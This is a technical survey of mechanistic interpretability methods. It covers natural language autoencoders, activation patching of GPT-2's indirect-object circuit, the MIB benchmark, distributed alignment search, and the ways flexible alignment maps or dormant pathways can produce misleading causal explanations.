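Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early evidence from Chalnev, who invented a similar method independently. His explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Zhang and Turner's experiment shows that explanations can identify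 activations without describing them correctly in a small model, but it doesn't show that a well-started NLA on a larger model is equally unreliable. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more accurate claims than theirs despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so a high FVE is no reason to trust an explanation.

Two groups have tried to change what training rewards. Lek and colleagues point out that the usual reward ignores some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that narrows this to left or right is informative, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four. The reconstructor's best single guess is therefore no more accurate, and the explanation gets no reward. Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between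 right and up, the explanation rules out up. This helps the reconstructor, so the explanation is rewarded. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of false claims.

Bazzani and Mossing used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 training steps. Claims that the judge could check against the text became substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague instead. The judge cannot check claims about the model's thinking, so those claims may be no more accurate than before. They could also look more trustworthy than they are, because the explanations containing them have fewer obvious mistakes.

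### Reading the activation or guessing from context

An explanation can be true and still reveal nothing about the model. If the verbalizer reconstructs the input text from the activation and then comments on that text, a person could learn as much by giving the text to another language model.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on questions used in earlier work, such as which currency a country uses. They compared a LatentQA-style decoder and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a prompt without any training, against the same language model reading the original text. The average accuracies were:

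| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA-style decoder, from activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, from activations | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Same model, from the text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Activations gave no advantage. Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This worked about as well as the decoder on most of the tasks. In a further experiment, the verbalizer contained information that the target model didn't, and its answers tended to draw on that information. An investigator could therefore wrongly attribute it to the target model.

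These experiments predate NLAs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably do well on most of their own tests, and that a verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't contain. But they argue that an NLA has less to make inferences from than a model with the whole conversation, because it sees only one activation. They also give more weight to what an NLA mentions unprompted, because a question put to an oracle can hint at the answer. For example, an oracle asked whether the user is Russian can guess yes.

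Bazzani and Mossing, who are both connected to Anthropic, compared NLA explanations with the original text in a test where the explanations could have done worse. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. The model received either the text or NLA explanations of four to eight activations from that text. The explanations led to more accurate answers with almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question. This is good evidence that an NLA can report things the model doesn't report when asked. It is weaker evidence about where that information comes from, because training could have taught the NLA's verbalizer to infer it from a reconstructed text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a more capable model could use.

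Secrets that aren't in the text make a cleaner test, as with the oracles and Taboo. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from a Taboo model's and had an NLA describe the difference, which revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. So these tools can extract information that isn't in the prompt. To know whether a particular explanation does so, we need outside evidence, such as the training data that confirmed the explanation of the Russian replies.

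Fine-tuning a model on a single secret may also make that secret unusually easy to read. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead studied behaviour that models showed without special training. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. AI agents saw the original conversation and a proposed edit like this one, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

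None of the three tools improved the predictions, whether the agent ran on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Several of the experimenters had also developed the NLA, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail. The tools did influence the agents' answers, but misled the agents about as often as they helped. The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, without connecting them. When a change did affect the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases.

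Bazzani and Mossing found the same limit when they tried to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the NLA helped. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. If so, a better translation won't provide that information, and researchers would have to change the prompt or the activations and observe the effect.

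## Testing whether the model uses the concept

Probes, feature labels and translated activations suggest what a model might represent. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers usually rely on activation patching, which replaces an activation with the value it has on another input.

### Swapping one activation

Millière and Buckner explain the procedure with two prompts, "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". A researcher runs the model on the France prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Germany prompt, which the model completes with "Berlin". The researcher runs the Germany prompt again, but replaces one activation with its saved value from the France run. If "Paris" becomes more likely, that activation carried information about the country, and later parts of the model used it.

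Every such experiment needs a clean prompt, a counterfactual prompt, an activation to replace and an output to measure. In the IOI experiments, the clean prompt was a sentence like the one about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues made the counterfactual prompt by putting three unrelated names into the same sentence, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the sentence doesn't indicate which name is the right answer. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time and measured the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", which averages 3.56 when no output is replaced.

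They inserted counterfactual activations into the clean run, the reverse of the France example. The two directions can give different results. Suppose two heads both copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. If either head is enough, damaging one in the clean run changes nothing, but restoring one in the counterfactual run brings back the correct answer. If the model needs both heads, damaging one breaks the answer, and restoring one doesn't repair it.

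A head can also affect the model's output indirectly, through later heads that use its output. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these indirect effects from direct ones. They replaced one head's output, held all the other heads at their clean values and let only the MLPs recompute, so any change in the final vector came directly from that head. The same method can measure how one head affects the query, key or value of another.

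### The circuit behind "Mary"

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They found three heads near the end of the network that directly raised the score of "Mary", and called them name movers. At the final "to", these heads gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. To check that name movers copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

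Path patching into the name movers' queries then turned up four heads that affect where the name movers look. These are the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), the same four whose swap made the model answer "John". When the researchers replaced their output, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John". Tracing back further led to heads that detect the repeated name. The whole circuit, meaning the set of components and connections that together carry out the task, has 26 of the model's 144 heads:

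| Type of head | Number | Role in the sentence about Mary and John |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal where it was |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find "went" through the record left there, and send the same kind of signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", pick up the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
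| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly take over if the name movers stop working |

Earlier work had found that, in text of the form A B … A, induction heads make B more likely to come next. In this circuit, their output instead gives later heads the position where the repeated name first occurred, so a head's role in one task is an unreliable guide to its role in another. Wang and colleagues could only guess at why the model has negative name movers, suggesting that lowering the score of the most likely name might protect it from large losses when it is wrong.

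The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first made the model unable to do the task.

### How the counterfactual and the measure change the result

The choice of counterfactual decides which information an experiment removes. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its earlier position. With activations from a sentence that has random names in the same positions, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45, because only the name signal was lost. Random names with the position signal inverted brought it to −1.96. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple formula to six such experiments:

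logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 if the signal is original and −1 if it is inverted, and the name variable is 0 if the name is random. A researcher who tried only random names would have greatly underestimated how much these heads matter.

The same technique showed where the position signal comes from. The researchers replaced the activations of the duplicate token and induction heads with activations from sentences with altered positions. This produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that they saw when they did the same to the S-inhibition heads. Activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position produced less than 8% of that drop.

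Researchers can also replace an activation with zero or with an average. Replacing it with zero gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on a head's usual output. Replacing it with an average removes only the information that varies across the averaged sentences. Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so an average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that some name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over the sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template.

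The result also depends on which output is measured. A head that raises every name's logit by the same amount makes "Mary" more likely but leaves the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. How well the model appears to do the task depends on the measure too. GPT-2 small prefers the right name of the two 99.3% of the time. It scored 92% on a different set of IOI sentences, where the right name had to be more likely than every other token. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7%.

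The 92% comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which supplies standard tasks and tests for comparing methods. They fix the counterfactual for every example because they think it largely defines the task. For instance, if the counterfactual replaces one name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model picks the right name over a random name, which may involve different parts of the network from those another counterfactual would test.

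### Backup heads and incomplete circuits

Wang and colleagues next removed all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated, including the eight backup name movers, and one of the negative name movers began to help the right answer. This test alone would have made the name movers look unimportant. Path patching had found them because it holds the other heads fixed, so those heads cannot compensate.

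The researchers suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. They had not tested the idea. Whatever the cause, it makes it hard to say when a circuit is complete. They proposed three criteria:

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit alone should perform like the whole model. With everything outside the circuit replaced by averages, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the original.
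- **Completeness.** After the same heads are removed from the circuit and from the model, the two should still perform alike. This held for random sets of heads and for whole types of head. But a search for the worst case found sets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, almost the full original difference.
- **Minimality.** Every head should make a difference in at least some situation. Each of the 26 changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

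Completeness is the most demanding of the three criteria, and the circuit fails it. A circuit can score well on faithfulness even when it leaves out components the model uses. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers was about as faithful as the full circuit, but removing random sets of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete. Similarly, if a model has two identical circuits and needs only one, either would look perfectly faithful on its own.

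### Comparing ways to find a circuit

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, and researchers have since automated much of the search. One part of *MIB* compares methods for scoring every connection in the network. Exact patching requires a separate run of the model for each connection. Attribution patching uses derivatives to estimate all the effects together. A more accurate version averages the derivatives at several points between the clean and counterfactual inputs.

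Mueller and colleagues build circuits of many sizes from the highest-scoring connections and calculate each one's faithfulness:

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* is the logit difference between the clean prompt's answer and the counterfactual's, and the empty circuit is the model with every component patched. If the full model scores 3, the empty circuit −3 and the circuit under test 2.4, then *f* is 5.4/6 = 0.9. The benchmark averages the distance between *f* and 1 over circuit sizes, so 0 is a perfect score. The last column is for a model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit, and gives the AUROC for picking out its connections:

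| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI (0 is best) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI (0 is best) | Known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, several points | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

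The version with several points did best overall. Exact patching did surprisingly badly in two of the three columns, given that attribution patching only approximates it. This may be partly because exact patching is so slow that it was run on fewer examples. Like attribution patching, it also measures each connection alone, and separate effects don't necessarily add up when many connections change together.

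Counterfactual activations gave much better circuits than average activations for GPT-2 small, but only slightly better ones for Qwen-2.5. The test also uses counterfactual activations, which favours methods that do the same. On the known circuit, average activations did slightly better.

A researcher also has to decide whether to look for only the parts that help the model or for all the parts that affect it. Without the negative name movers, a circuit can prefer "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition in which one method's circuits for GPT-2 small had an average faithfulness of 1.85, so they perform the task well but describe the model poorly.

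Competition entries improved on several of the benchmark's scores. One team dropped connections that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others. Its circuits matched the full model very closely on IOI, but scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 8B, where the several-point method had scored 0.14. Another team averaged the scores of several methods and did best at finding the parts that help. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

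### Testing a whole algorithm

A circuit shows which parts of a model perform a task, but not which algorithm they carry out. Causal abstraction is the standard for the stronger claim that the model carries out a particular algorithm. Informally, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing something in the network always has the same effect as the corresponding change in the algorithm.

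Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state this as an equation. In slightly simplified notation, for every input *x* and every change *i*,

τ(*N*(*x*; *i*)) = *A*(τ(*x*); τ(*i*))

*N*(*x*; *i*) stands for all the values in the network when it processes *x* with some activations forced to the values in *i*. *A* is the equivalent for the algorithm and its variables, and τ translates from the network's terms into the algorithm's. So changing the network and then translating the result should give the same values as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

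Researchers can't test every possible change to a network's internal values, so they use interchange interventions, which only insert values that the network produces on another input. The input being processed is called the base, and the input that supplies the new value is called the source.

A researcher might hypothesize that a model adds three numbers by first computing *P* = *X* + *Y* and then *P* + *Z*. To test this, the researcher runs the model on a base input, 3 + 4 + 5, where *P* should be 7, and a source input, 1 + 1 + 7, where *P* should be 2. The researcher then copies the activations thought to hold *P* from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right and those activations do hold *P*, the model should now compute 2 + 5 and answer 7, even though the correct answers are 12 for the base and 9 for the source.

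Other answers would suggest other explanations. If the activations held only the first number, the model would answer 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, and if they held the sum of the last two, it would answer 3 + 8 = 11. An answer of 9 would be ambiguous. The swap might have carried over the source's whole sum, or only its middle number, since 3 + 1 + 5 is also 9. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy:

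IIA = (pairs for which the network's answer after the swap equals the algorithm's) / (all pairs tested)

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a score of 1 for every variable means that all the swaps had the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. The score applies only to the variables and inputs the researcher tested.

### Learning where a variable is stored

The earliest searches assumed that each variable had its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show how this can fail with a network small enough to calculate by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

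*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

and answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

Suppose the researcher thinks that *h*₁ stores the first input. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), so replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the answer to "true". Replacing the base's *h*₁ with the source's value, 0.60, gives a total of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". The hypothesis fails only because the formulas rotate the input vector by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains some of both inputs. If the researcher rotates the activations back, swaps the first number and rotates them forward again, the total is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

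Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the rotation from data. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a place in the network and the number of dimensions *k* that a variable may occupy. The algorithm then generates training examples, each with a base, a source and the answer that the model should give after the swap. For the sums above, one example would be (3, 4, 5), (1, 1, 7) and the answer 7. The swap itself is

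*h*′ = *h*(base) + *R*ᵀ(*Rh*(source) − *Rh*(base))

*R* is a matrix with *k* rows of length 1, all at right angles to each other. It reads off the activation's position along those *k* directions, and the formula gives the base activation the source's position there while leaving all other directions alone. The rest of the model then processes *h*′. Training minimises

*L* = −average of log *p*(answer after the swap | base, *h*′)

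Gradient descent changes only *R*, while the model's weights stay fixed. With plain DAS, the researcher has to try several values of *k*, but a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns *k* too.

DAS trains on the same score that researchers want to report, so they need to test it on new pairs. Geiger and colleagues' original tables give accuracy on the training pairs, but Mueller and colleagues keep a private test set. For IOI, that set has names and objects that don't occur in the public data.

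In Geiger and colleagues' first experiment, a small network received two pairs of objects and had to output "true" if the objects were equal in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. DAS found both equality relations in the first layer with an IIA of up to 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60. The rival hypothesis that the layer stores the first object itself scored about 0.5, no better than chance.

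Their second experiment shows that a perfect score can be misleading. They fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, again with an IIA of 1.00. But when they searched inside that variable, they could split it almost perfectly into two parts, each storing one of the words. The layer therefore still held both words, and the model might not compare them until a later layer. In the equality network, the same check failed to recover the first object, which supports the claim that this network stores the relation itself.

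The search can also find structure that training didn't put there. On random networks, DAS's accuracy stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small but rose once the layer was far larger than the input. A more flexible mapping increases this risk, and Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted mapping can match almost any network to any algorithm.

Even a correct mapping can create activations that the model never produces on its own. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found such shifts with DAS, SAE reconstructions and difference-of-means vectors. A shift is harmless if later layers don't use the directions involved.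 Otherwise it may trigger pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive, and the model can then give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts in a 7-billion-parameter model, without losing accuracy, by adding a term to the training objective.

### Which methods find variables best

The other part of *MIB* tests whether each method can find one variable of a given algorithm inside the model. For multiple-choice questions, the variable is the position of the right answer. For addition, it is whether to carry a one. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1, so replacing it with the 0 from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. A third task uses facts about cities, and a method has to change the continent the model gives for a city without changing the country or language.

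The table gives IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Method | Answer position | Carry | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) |
| Selected entries of the activation | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) |

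DAS has an advantage because it uses the algorithm to learn its directions, while the three methods in the middle use it only to choose among existing units. SAE features did worse than the raw entries of the activation, and this comparison is more informative because both methods chose their units in the same way. The result doesn't show that a single entry means anything, since a method can select many entries together.

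The carry results are weak. Swapping the carry between two random sums should leave the answer unchanged about half the time, so a swap that does nothing would be right on about half of those pairs. Mueller and colleagues added pairs for which the answer should always change. They describe Llama's results as faint signs of success and Gemma 2 2B's as chance. Llama's tokenizer encodes a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma's encodes each digit separately, which could explain the difference. It is also possible that neither model has a carry variable.

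On IOI, the methods had to separate the two signals in the S-inhibition heads. Three of the four heads best matched the position signal, and one best matched the name signal. DAS did somewhat better than assigning whole heads. Its average squared error in predicting the logit difference was 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for whole heads.

The benchmark leaves out examples the model gets wrong, so these scores describe the model only when it is right. In the later competition, one team added non-linear functions to DAS during training. This raised average accuracy for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%, but the one variant tested on the carry did no better than plain DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method may itself have learned the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls.

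### When an algorithm fits only some inputs

An IIA of 70% is hard to interpret because the algorithm might be right for most inputs or a misleading description of all of them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied this ambiguity in a GPT-2 small model they had fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10.

They used DAS to test seven hypotheses about what each layer stores: each number separately, each of the three pairwise sums, or the total. Up to layer 4, they could find the three separate numbers. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other pairwise sums, probably because tokens can't attend to later ones, so the model can combine the first two numbers before it processes the third. But no pairwise sum fitted perfectly, and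 the shift from separate numbers to the total was gradual.

The total scored 100% at every layer, but this hypothesis doesn't specify how the model computes the total. Removing claims from a hypothesis can always make it more accurate. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measure a hypothesis's strength, which they define as the share of inputs that it explains with some intermediate step.

The method then allows for the model using different algorithms on different inputs. For instance, the model might add the first two numbers first when *X* is small and the last two first when *X* is larger. To find which inputs share an algorithm, the method takes every pair of inputs and tries the swap in both directions. A pair scores 1 for an algorithm if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. For each algorithm, the method starts a group with the inputs that swap successfully with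 the most others, then adds more inputs as long as the average score stays above a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest group to its algorithm and repeats the process with the remaining inputs. Inputs that fit no algorithm are assigned to the hypothesis with no intermediate steps.

Their clearest results come from a second task, in which the model evaluates logical expressions such as "not (not *X* and *Y*)". With the threshold at 100%, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the 64 possible inputs at layer 10. One combination of algorithms covered 75% and another 88%. With the threshold at 80%, single algorithms already covered every input, so combining them added no coverage.

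Some improvement was inevitable, because each extra algorithm can account for inputs that the others did not. The researchers also used the swap results to form the groups, and scored each group only on swaps within it. They could list every possible input in these tasks, but for ordinary text they could not, and would need a rule for predicting which algorithm the model will use on a new input. If predictions made with that rule matched the results of new swaps, that would be good evidence that the model switches between algorithms.

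## How a flexible mapping can produce a false match

Every swap test depends on an alignment map, a function that matches parts of the activations to variables of the proposed algorithm. DAS restricts this map to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not. A map that could also bend the space might find variables that a rotation misses, but it can also find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, an arbitrarily complex map can match any network perfectly to any algorithm for the same task.

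### A map that does the work itself

The proof constructs such a map. For example, suppose a model adds three numbers from 1 to 9, and a layer's activation has two entries. The map replaces each activation with a code in which both entries contain the whole input. The activation for 3 + 4 + 5 becomes (345, 345), and the one for 1 + 1 + 7 becomes (117, 117). A researcher who thinks the first entry stores *P* = *X* + *Y* can always read *P* from it. From 117, the researcher can tell that *X* and *Y* are both 1, so *P* is 2.

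To test the hypothesis, the researcher copies the first entry of the second sum's code into the first sum's code, which gives (117, 345). The map then turns this code back into an activation so that the rest of the network can run. No input has a code with two different entries, so the map can assign (117, 345) to any unused activation. Here, it assigns the code to one that makes the network output 2 + 5 = 7, as the hypothesis predicts. If the map does this for every mixed code, the IIA is 1.

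A researcher who thinks the network stores *P* = *Y* + *Z* can use the same codes. The map only has to send (117, 345) to an activation that makes the network answer 3 + 8 = 11. This hypothesis also scores 1 on the same network. In both cases, the map computed the predicted answer and then output an activation that would produce it.

The five assumptions make each step possible:

- The inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one, as all possible texts can. The space of activations is too large to list, so there are always unused ones left.
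- Different inputs give different activations at every layer. Otherwise a code couldn't name its input. Sutter and colleagues proved that this is almost certain for randomly initialised transformers, if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer, so the map has something to choose. This can fail for some language models, but seems to hold in practice.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
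- The network solves the task. When nobody swaps anything, its answers have to agree with the algorithm's.

The proof shows that the map exists, but not that training could find it. Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The map also turns mixed codes into activations that no input produces, the kind of shift Grant and colleagues warned about.

### Trained maps on untrained networks

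Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map to see what happens in practice. The identity map swaps individual neurons, the linear map is the one DAS uses, and the non-linear map is a reversible neural network whose size they could vary.

They first returned to the task of comparing two pairs of objects. With the linear map, IIA for the two equality relations fell substantially in the network's third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had also found. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. Whether the network still seems to keep the two relations separate in the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

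IIA stayed around 50% with every map for the hypothesis that the network stores the first object itself, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on 1.28 million swaps, it scored no more than 55% even on those swaps. It scored over 99% on a training set of 1,000, so it could memorise a small set but probably lacked the capacity to learn the full function. The activations still contained information about the object, since no two of 1.28 million inputs gave the same activation. But inputs with the same equality relations had activations very close together, which would make them hard for the map to separate.

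The IOI experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed variable was whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two names counted as possible answers, so guessing would again give about 50%. The non-linear map reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models can't do the task and so fall outside the theorem.

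In the 410-million-parameter model, the ability to do the task appeared at around training step 3,000. Maps of different complexity behaved differently over the course of training:

| Map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
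| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy, close to perfect at the end |

Simpler maps are therefore enough as training proceeds. We would expect this if the model gradually learns to store the variable in an accessible form, which leaves the map less to compute.

Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss structure that the network uses. For example, Sutter and colleagues cite a finding by Csordás and colleagues that recurrent networks, an older architecture, store sequences in a non-linear form. But without the linear restriction, researchers can match the algorithm to a network that has learned nothing, so a match is no longer evidence that the network uses the algorithm. The table suggests that the linear map is more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't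 justify it formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task too.

### Many explanations of one small network

Limiting the mapping doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined networks small enough for a computer to check the possible explanations one by one. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

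There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to compute "*A* or *B*" and "*A* and *B*", then check that the first is true and the second false. Another is to compute "*A* but not *B*" and "*B* but not *A*", then check whether either is true. The two methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate values can differ. When *A* and *B* are both true, both intermediate values are true in the first method and false in the second.

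The researchers ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to assign a logical operation to each neuron in each circuit, and found an average of 535.8 consistent assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including some for each candidate. So the swap test did not establish which algorithm the network uses or where it stores the variables.

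The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median was 38 from the circuit search and 8 from the algorithm search. With five, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The search skipped the denser circuits, so these counts are underestimates.

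Many of the 85 circuits may not be serious competing explanations. A circuit only had to give the right answers when run alone, so two circuits could differ by a connection that does nothing. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same parts from the circuit and the model, might eliminate some of them. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss because both passed the swaps, although a network with four possible inputs allows few swaps that could expose a wrong explanation.

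It's hard to say how much of this carries over to language models. The number of explanations fell when the researchers trained one network on up to four logical operations at once, possibly because it had less spare capacity. A language model learns far more tasks than that, so it may have fewer competing explanations. But the problem persisted in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

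Looking for the simplest explanation didn't single one out in these experiments either. It does rule out algorithms with useless steps, and as Pîslar and colleagues point out, every task has infinitely many of those.

Whether several valid explanations are a problem depends on the researcher's goal. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares the situation to classical mechanics, whose two standard formulations assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. A researcher who only wants to predict or steer the model can use whichever explanation works, but one who wants to remove a behaviour may disable one perfect circuit and leave another intact.

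### Swaps that open an unused pathway

Even a map that swaps a single direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that simply returns its input *x*. Its three hidden neurons have the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third.

Only the third neuron carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is called disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant.

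Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, with activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Suppose a researcher replaces the base's value along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, (0.71, 0.71, 0), with the source's value. The source's value is 2.83 higher, so the swap adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (2, 2, 0). The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The researcher would conclude that this direction stores *x*. But the information about the source came only from the first neuron, and the swap changed the output through the second neuron, which ordinary inputs never activate. Copying both neurons' values from the source would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

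Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two parts of a circuit. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected. On IOI, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to store the position of a name, although that layer has almost no role in Wang and colleagues' circuit. They also found a direction for the same information where they expected it based on the circuit, and confirmed that one with further experiments.

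Dormant pathways may also explain an odd result about editing facts. Researchers can change where a model places the Eiffel Tower by slightly adjusting the weights of one layer, and Hase and colleagues found that this works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit. The edit could therefore create a route to the new answer without changing the part of the model that stores the old one.

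In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that these effects are facts about how networks represent information, and that a good method should find them. A layer could contain two copies of a variable that normally cancel out, as in *x* − *x* + *x*, and the swap would then reveal one of them. Makelov and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it implausible that nearly every MLP layer would contain such a pair.

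In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticize the test for illusions. Makelov and colleagues remove from a direction the part that later layers ignore, then repeat the swap, and treat a much smaller effect as a warning sign. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third neuron, which does carry *x*. Removing the ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction.

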